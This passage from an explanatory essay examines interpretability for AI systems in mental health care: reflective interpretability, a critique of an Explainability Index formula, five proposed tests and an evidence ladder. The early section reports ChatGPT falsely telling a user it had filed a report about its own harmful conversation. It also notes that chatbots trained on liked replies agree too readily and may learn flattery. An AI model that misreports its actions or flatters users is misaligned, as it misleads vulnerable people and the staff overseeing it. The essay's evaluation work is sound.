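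Pendse and colleagues propose "reflective interpretability", which has three parts. Users should be able to make sense of how a chatbot produced its reply. They should know the limits of the support it can offer and what triggers those limits. The design should also encourage them to interpret replies for themselves rather than take them as instructions. The researchers avoid the word "explainability" because they think an explanation makes the patient a passive recipient of an expert's knowledge.

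Their practical suggestions come from mental health care:

- A therapist usually begins by explaining her role and its limits. A chatbot could do the same when a conversation about spreadsheets turns into one about a divorce.
- Some psychiatric patients write down in advance how they want to be treated in a crisis. Chatbot users could list their own warning signs and the people they would want to talk to.
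- Psychiatrists adjust a drug's dose in response to the patient's feedback. A chatbot could ask which approach helps and show how its reply would differ under another kind of therapy.
- Patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. Chatbot users could report a harmful conversation to staff who would investigate it and tell them why it happened.

The last suggestion responds to a real case in which a man who felt that ChatGPT had led him into delusions of saving the world tried to report this to OpenAI. ChatGPT misled him into thinking it had filed a report, and the company's support team sent him standard replies.

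Ruth can benefit from this approach without understanding a neural network. Before she asks about the leaving party, the app could show her a notice that its training favoured replies users liked, so it may agree with her too readily. It could also show her a reply in the style of a therapy in which people gradually face what they fear, so she would see that a quiet evening was one option among several.

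Asking Ruth "which approach helps you most?" could, however, teach the chatbot to flatter her if the company used her preferences as a reward. Pendse and colleagues warn that extra steps might put off people who came to the chatbot because it was easy to use. Showing raw reasoning could also hurt users, they note, for instance if a user read that the chatbot's next step was to persuade her to change her beliefs. They haven't tested their proposals on users, and they suggest measuring whether such features increase people's sense of agency without making them less willing to use the support.

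### A score that rewards consistency

A hospital might prefer a single number to all this. Singh (2024), in *Explainability Metrics in Reinforcement-Based Therapy Systems*, proposes an Explainability Index with three components:

EI = 0.4 × PT + 0.3 × RA + 0.3 × CA

PT stands for policy transparency, RA for reward attribution and CA for clinical alignment. Singh considers a system highly interpretable if it scores 0.80 or more.

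The formula for policy transparency is PT = 1 − H/Hmax. H is the entropy of the policy's choice, a measure of how random it is, and Hmax is the entropy when every action is equally likely. With two actions, one with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) and Hmax = 1.

| Policy | Can people see how it chooses? | PT |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that always gives the same answer for the same patient | No | 1 |
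| Standard LinUCB, including its bonus for uncertainty | Yes, if it shows its scores | 1 |
| Phone app that sends a prompt with a logged probability of 80% | Yes, if the log also explains the probability | 0.28 |
| Written instruction to toss a coin | Yes | 0 |

So the formula measures consistency rather than transparency. An unreadable network gets the highest score, while a coin toss gets zero even if its rule is plainly stated. The formula also does not detect the exploration in the pain programme, because LinUCB explores without random draws.

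The measure could encourage worse design. HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves limit the probability of a message, so they could never score above 0.28 for transparency. Even if they scored 1 on the other two components, their index would be only 0.71. Their designers could raise it by removing the randomness that lets researchers measure whether the messages work.

Reward attribution is the average size of the SHAP values, whether or not they are correct. Dana's were 0.5 and 0.7, for an average of 0.6. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the program would make the same recommendations, but the average would rise to 6. Singh doesn't mention any rescaling to prevent this.

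Clinical alignment is the share of cases in which the system's choice is close enough to the clinician's. The two can agree even if the clinician doesn't understand how the system chose. A network that copied clinicians perfectly would score 1, while a readable rule that corrected one of their common mistakes would score lower. With Dana's 0.6 for reward attribution, the copying network would get an index of 0.4 + 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.88, which counts as highly interpretable under Singh's threshold.

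Singh reports an index of 0.83 for the proposed system and 0.61 for a baseline, but describes no patients, dataset or participating clinicians, so nobody can check what the scores represent. Singh also gives the improvement as 27% in the abstract and 36% in the main text, and only 36% matches the reported scores.

### Five proposed tests

The tests below combine evidence from the earlier cases and are not an established standard. The pass marks in the examples are illustrations, and a clinic should set its own before it sees any results.

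| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Reward | The developers disclose every part of the reward, its weight and the discount factor, and clinicians who did not build the system defend these choices |
| Prediction | People who have only the explanation can predict how the recommendation changes when the patient's state changes, including in high-risk groups |
| Data support | Each recommendation shows how many similar patients received that treatment, and the system makes none when there are too few |
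| Chance and version | The clinician can find out whether exploration or a random draw decided the treatment, and whether the last reviewed version would have chosen differently |
| Planted errors | Clinicians reject more wrong recommendations with the explanation than without it, and not many more good ones |

**Reward.** Zhao recommends that researchers also explain the evidence linking a proxy to patients' benefit and show what happens when they vary the important weights. With the charge of 0.5 points for therapist time, the program recommends the message for Dana at any discount factor above 0.25, so a small change to the actual factor of 0.9 would not alter its recommendation. But for the average patient, the message scores only 0.1 higher than a session, and a charge of 0.3 would change the recommendation to a session. The program passes if the clinic's therapists know this and can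 justify choosing 0.5 over 0.3.

To test whether an explanation helps therapists predict the program's recommendations, the clinic could alter facts in 200 patients' records and ask therapists what the program would recommend for each. Suppose the program recommends a message for 140 of the altered records and a session for 60. A therapist who always guessed "message" would be right 70% of the time. If therapists who read "main factor: improved sleep" get 144 right (72%), the explanation has barely helped them. If a short list of rules helps them get 186 right (93%), it passes an overall mark of 90%.

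The clinic should apply the same mark to high-risk groups. The decision tree copied from Dana's program would fail because it was usually wrong about patients who had recently stopped taking antidepressants. Since the policy acts repeatedly, therapists should also try to predict its choices for simulated patients over several weeks. Such tests are rare. Pendse and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than 1% of papers on explainability and interpretability included a study with people.

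An explanation can predict a system's output well without being faithful to how the system produces it. Rudin describes a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Race correlates with both, so an explanation based on race could predict the program's output fairly well, although the program never uses race. The clinic therefore needs some records in which it changes one fact, such as Dana's sleep, and leaves related facts, such as her questionnaire score, unchanged.

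**Data support.** Suppose a sepsis policy recommends a high dose for Grace, but only two of the 40 similar patients received it, and one of them died. The data are compatible with a death rate from about 1% to 99%, so the system should show that it has no reliable recommendation. If 100 similar patients had received the dose and 20 had died, the range would be about 13% to 29%, which a clinic might accept. The system should count only patients in Grace's situation because, as Zhao notes, even millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare treatment for a rare condition. Even a large count wouldn't reveal that doctors had chosen the dose because of a sign nobody recorded, such as mottled skin.

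An explanation would have to show whether chance affected the decision and whether an earlier version of the system would have decided differently. For Ray's 15-minute call, the therapist's screen could say: "Predicted benefit is higher for the 45-minute call (0.60 against 0.50). The system chose the 15-minute call because it has tried that option less often." The screen would also show whether last month's reviewed version would have chosen the 45-minute call. A full decision log would let an auditor confirm both statements. In a trial like Oralytics, telling Lena about the random draw each evening might change how she responded to the prompts, so the researchers could explain the randomisation when she enrolled and give her the details afterwards.

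**Planted errors.** Suppose clinicians, assigned at random to see explanations or not, review 200 wrong recommendations and 1,800 good ones under each condition.

| | Without explanation | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Good recommendations rejected | 20% | 21% | 33% |

Explanation A passes because it helps clinicians catch 13 percentage points more of the errors (95% interval about 4 to 22, or somewhat wider if each clinician's decisions resemble one another) and hardly changes how they respond to good advice. Explanation B fails because it only made clinicians more suspicious of all the advice. This test suits systems that advise a clinician. For a chatbot, professional reviewers could look for planted errors in transcripts, but it would be unfair to expect Ruth to catch them while she was anxious.

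Not every system needs all five tests. Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. For a toothbrushing reminder, the reward test and a good log would probably be enough. A policy that sets vasopressor doses should pass all five, and it would still need other evidence.

### Where the tests fit on the evidence ladder

Zhao's evidence ladder has six rungs, from defining the problem to monitoring a system in use. Higher rungs depend on lower ones but don't replace them. The first two columns below follow Zhao, and the other two apply the proposed tests.

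| Rung | Question | What the tests contribute | What explanation cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem clinically faithful? | The reward test | Agreement about whose interests should count |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | The data-support test, in part | Causes that nobody recorded |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Nothing directly | The estimate and its uncertainty |
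| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible changes? | The prediction test, in part | Whether patients would still do well |
| Prospective study | Does the intervention help in practice? | The planted-error test, in part | Patients' actual results |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | The chance-and-version test, in part | Results under later versions |

Explanation helps most with formulation, because people can't judge an objective they haven't seen. It can't supply the evidence needed for estimation or a prospective study. Dana's clinic could know the exact reward, rule and data behind every message and still not know whether its patients recovered more often.

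The planted-error test is only a small part of a prospective study. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, which creates a joint policy of clinician and software. If therapists replaced three in ten of the program's messages with sessions, Dana's clinic would need to find out how patients fared under that mixture, which a trial where every patient got exactly what the program recommended would not show.

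The lifecycle requirement is hardest to meet for systems that learn during use. Zhao wants clinics to monitor recommendations, overrides and outcomes, and to respond to significant changes with a review, a return to an earlier version or a new prospective evaluation. A computer can recalculate data support after every update, but nobody can repeat the planted-error test every night. One compromise would be to run each new version on the same 1,000 past patients and require a human review once more than 20 recommendations differ from those of the last fully tested version. Comparing it only with the previous night's version would miss gradual change. If the recommendations for five more patients changed every night, each nightly comparison would stay below the limit, but after 20 nights the recommendations for 100 patients would differ from those of the tested version.
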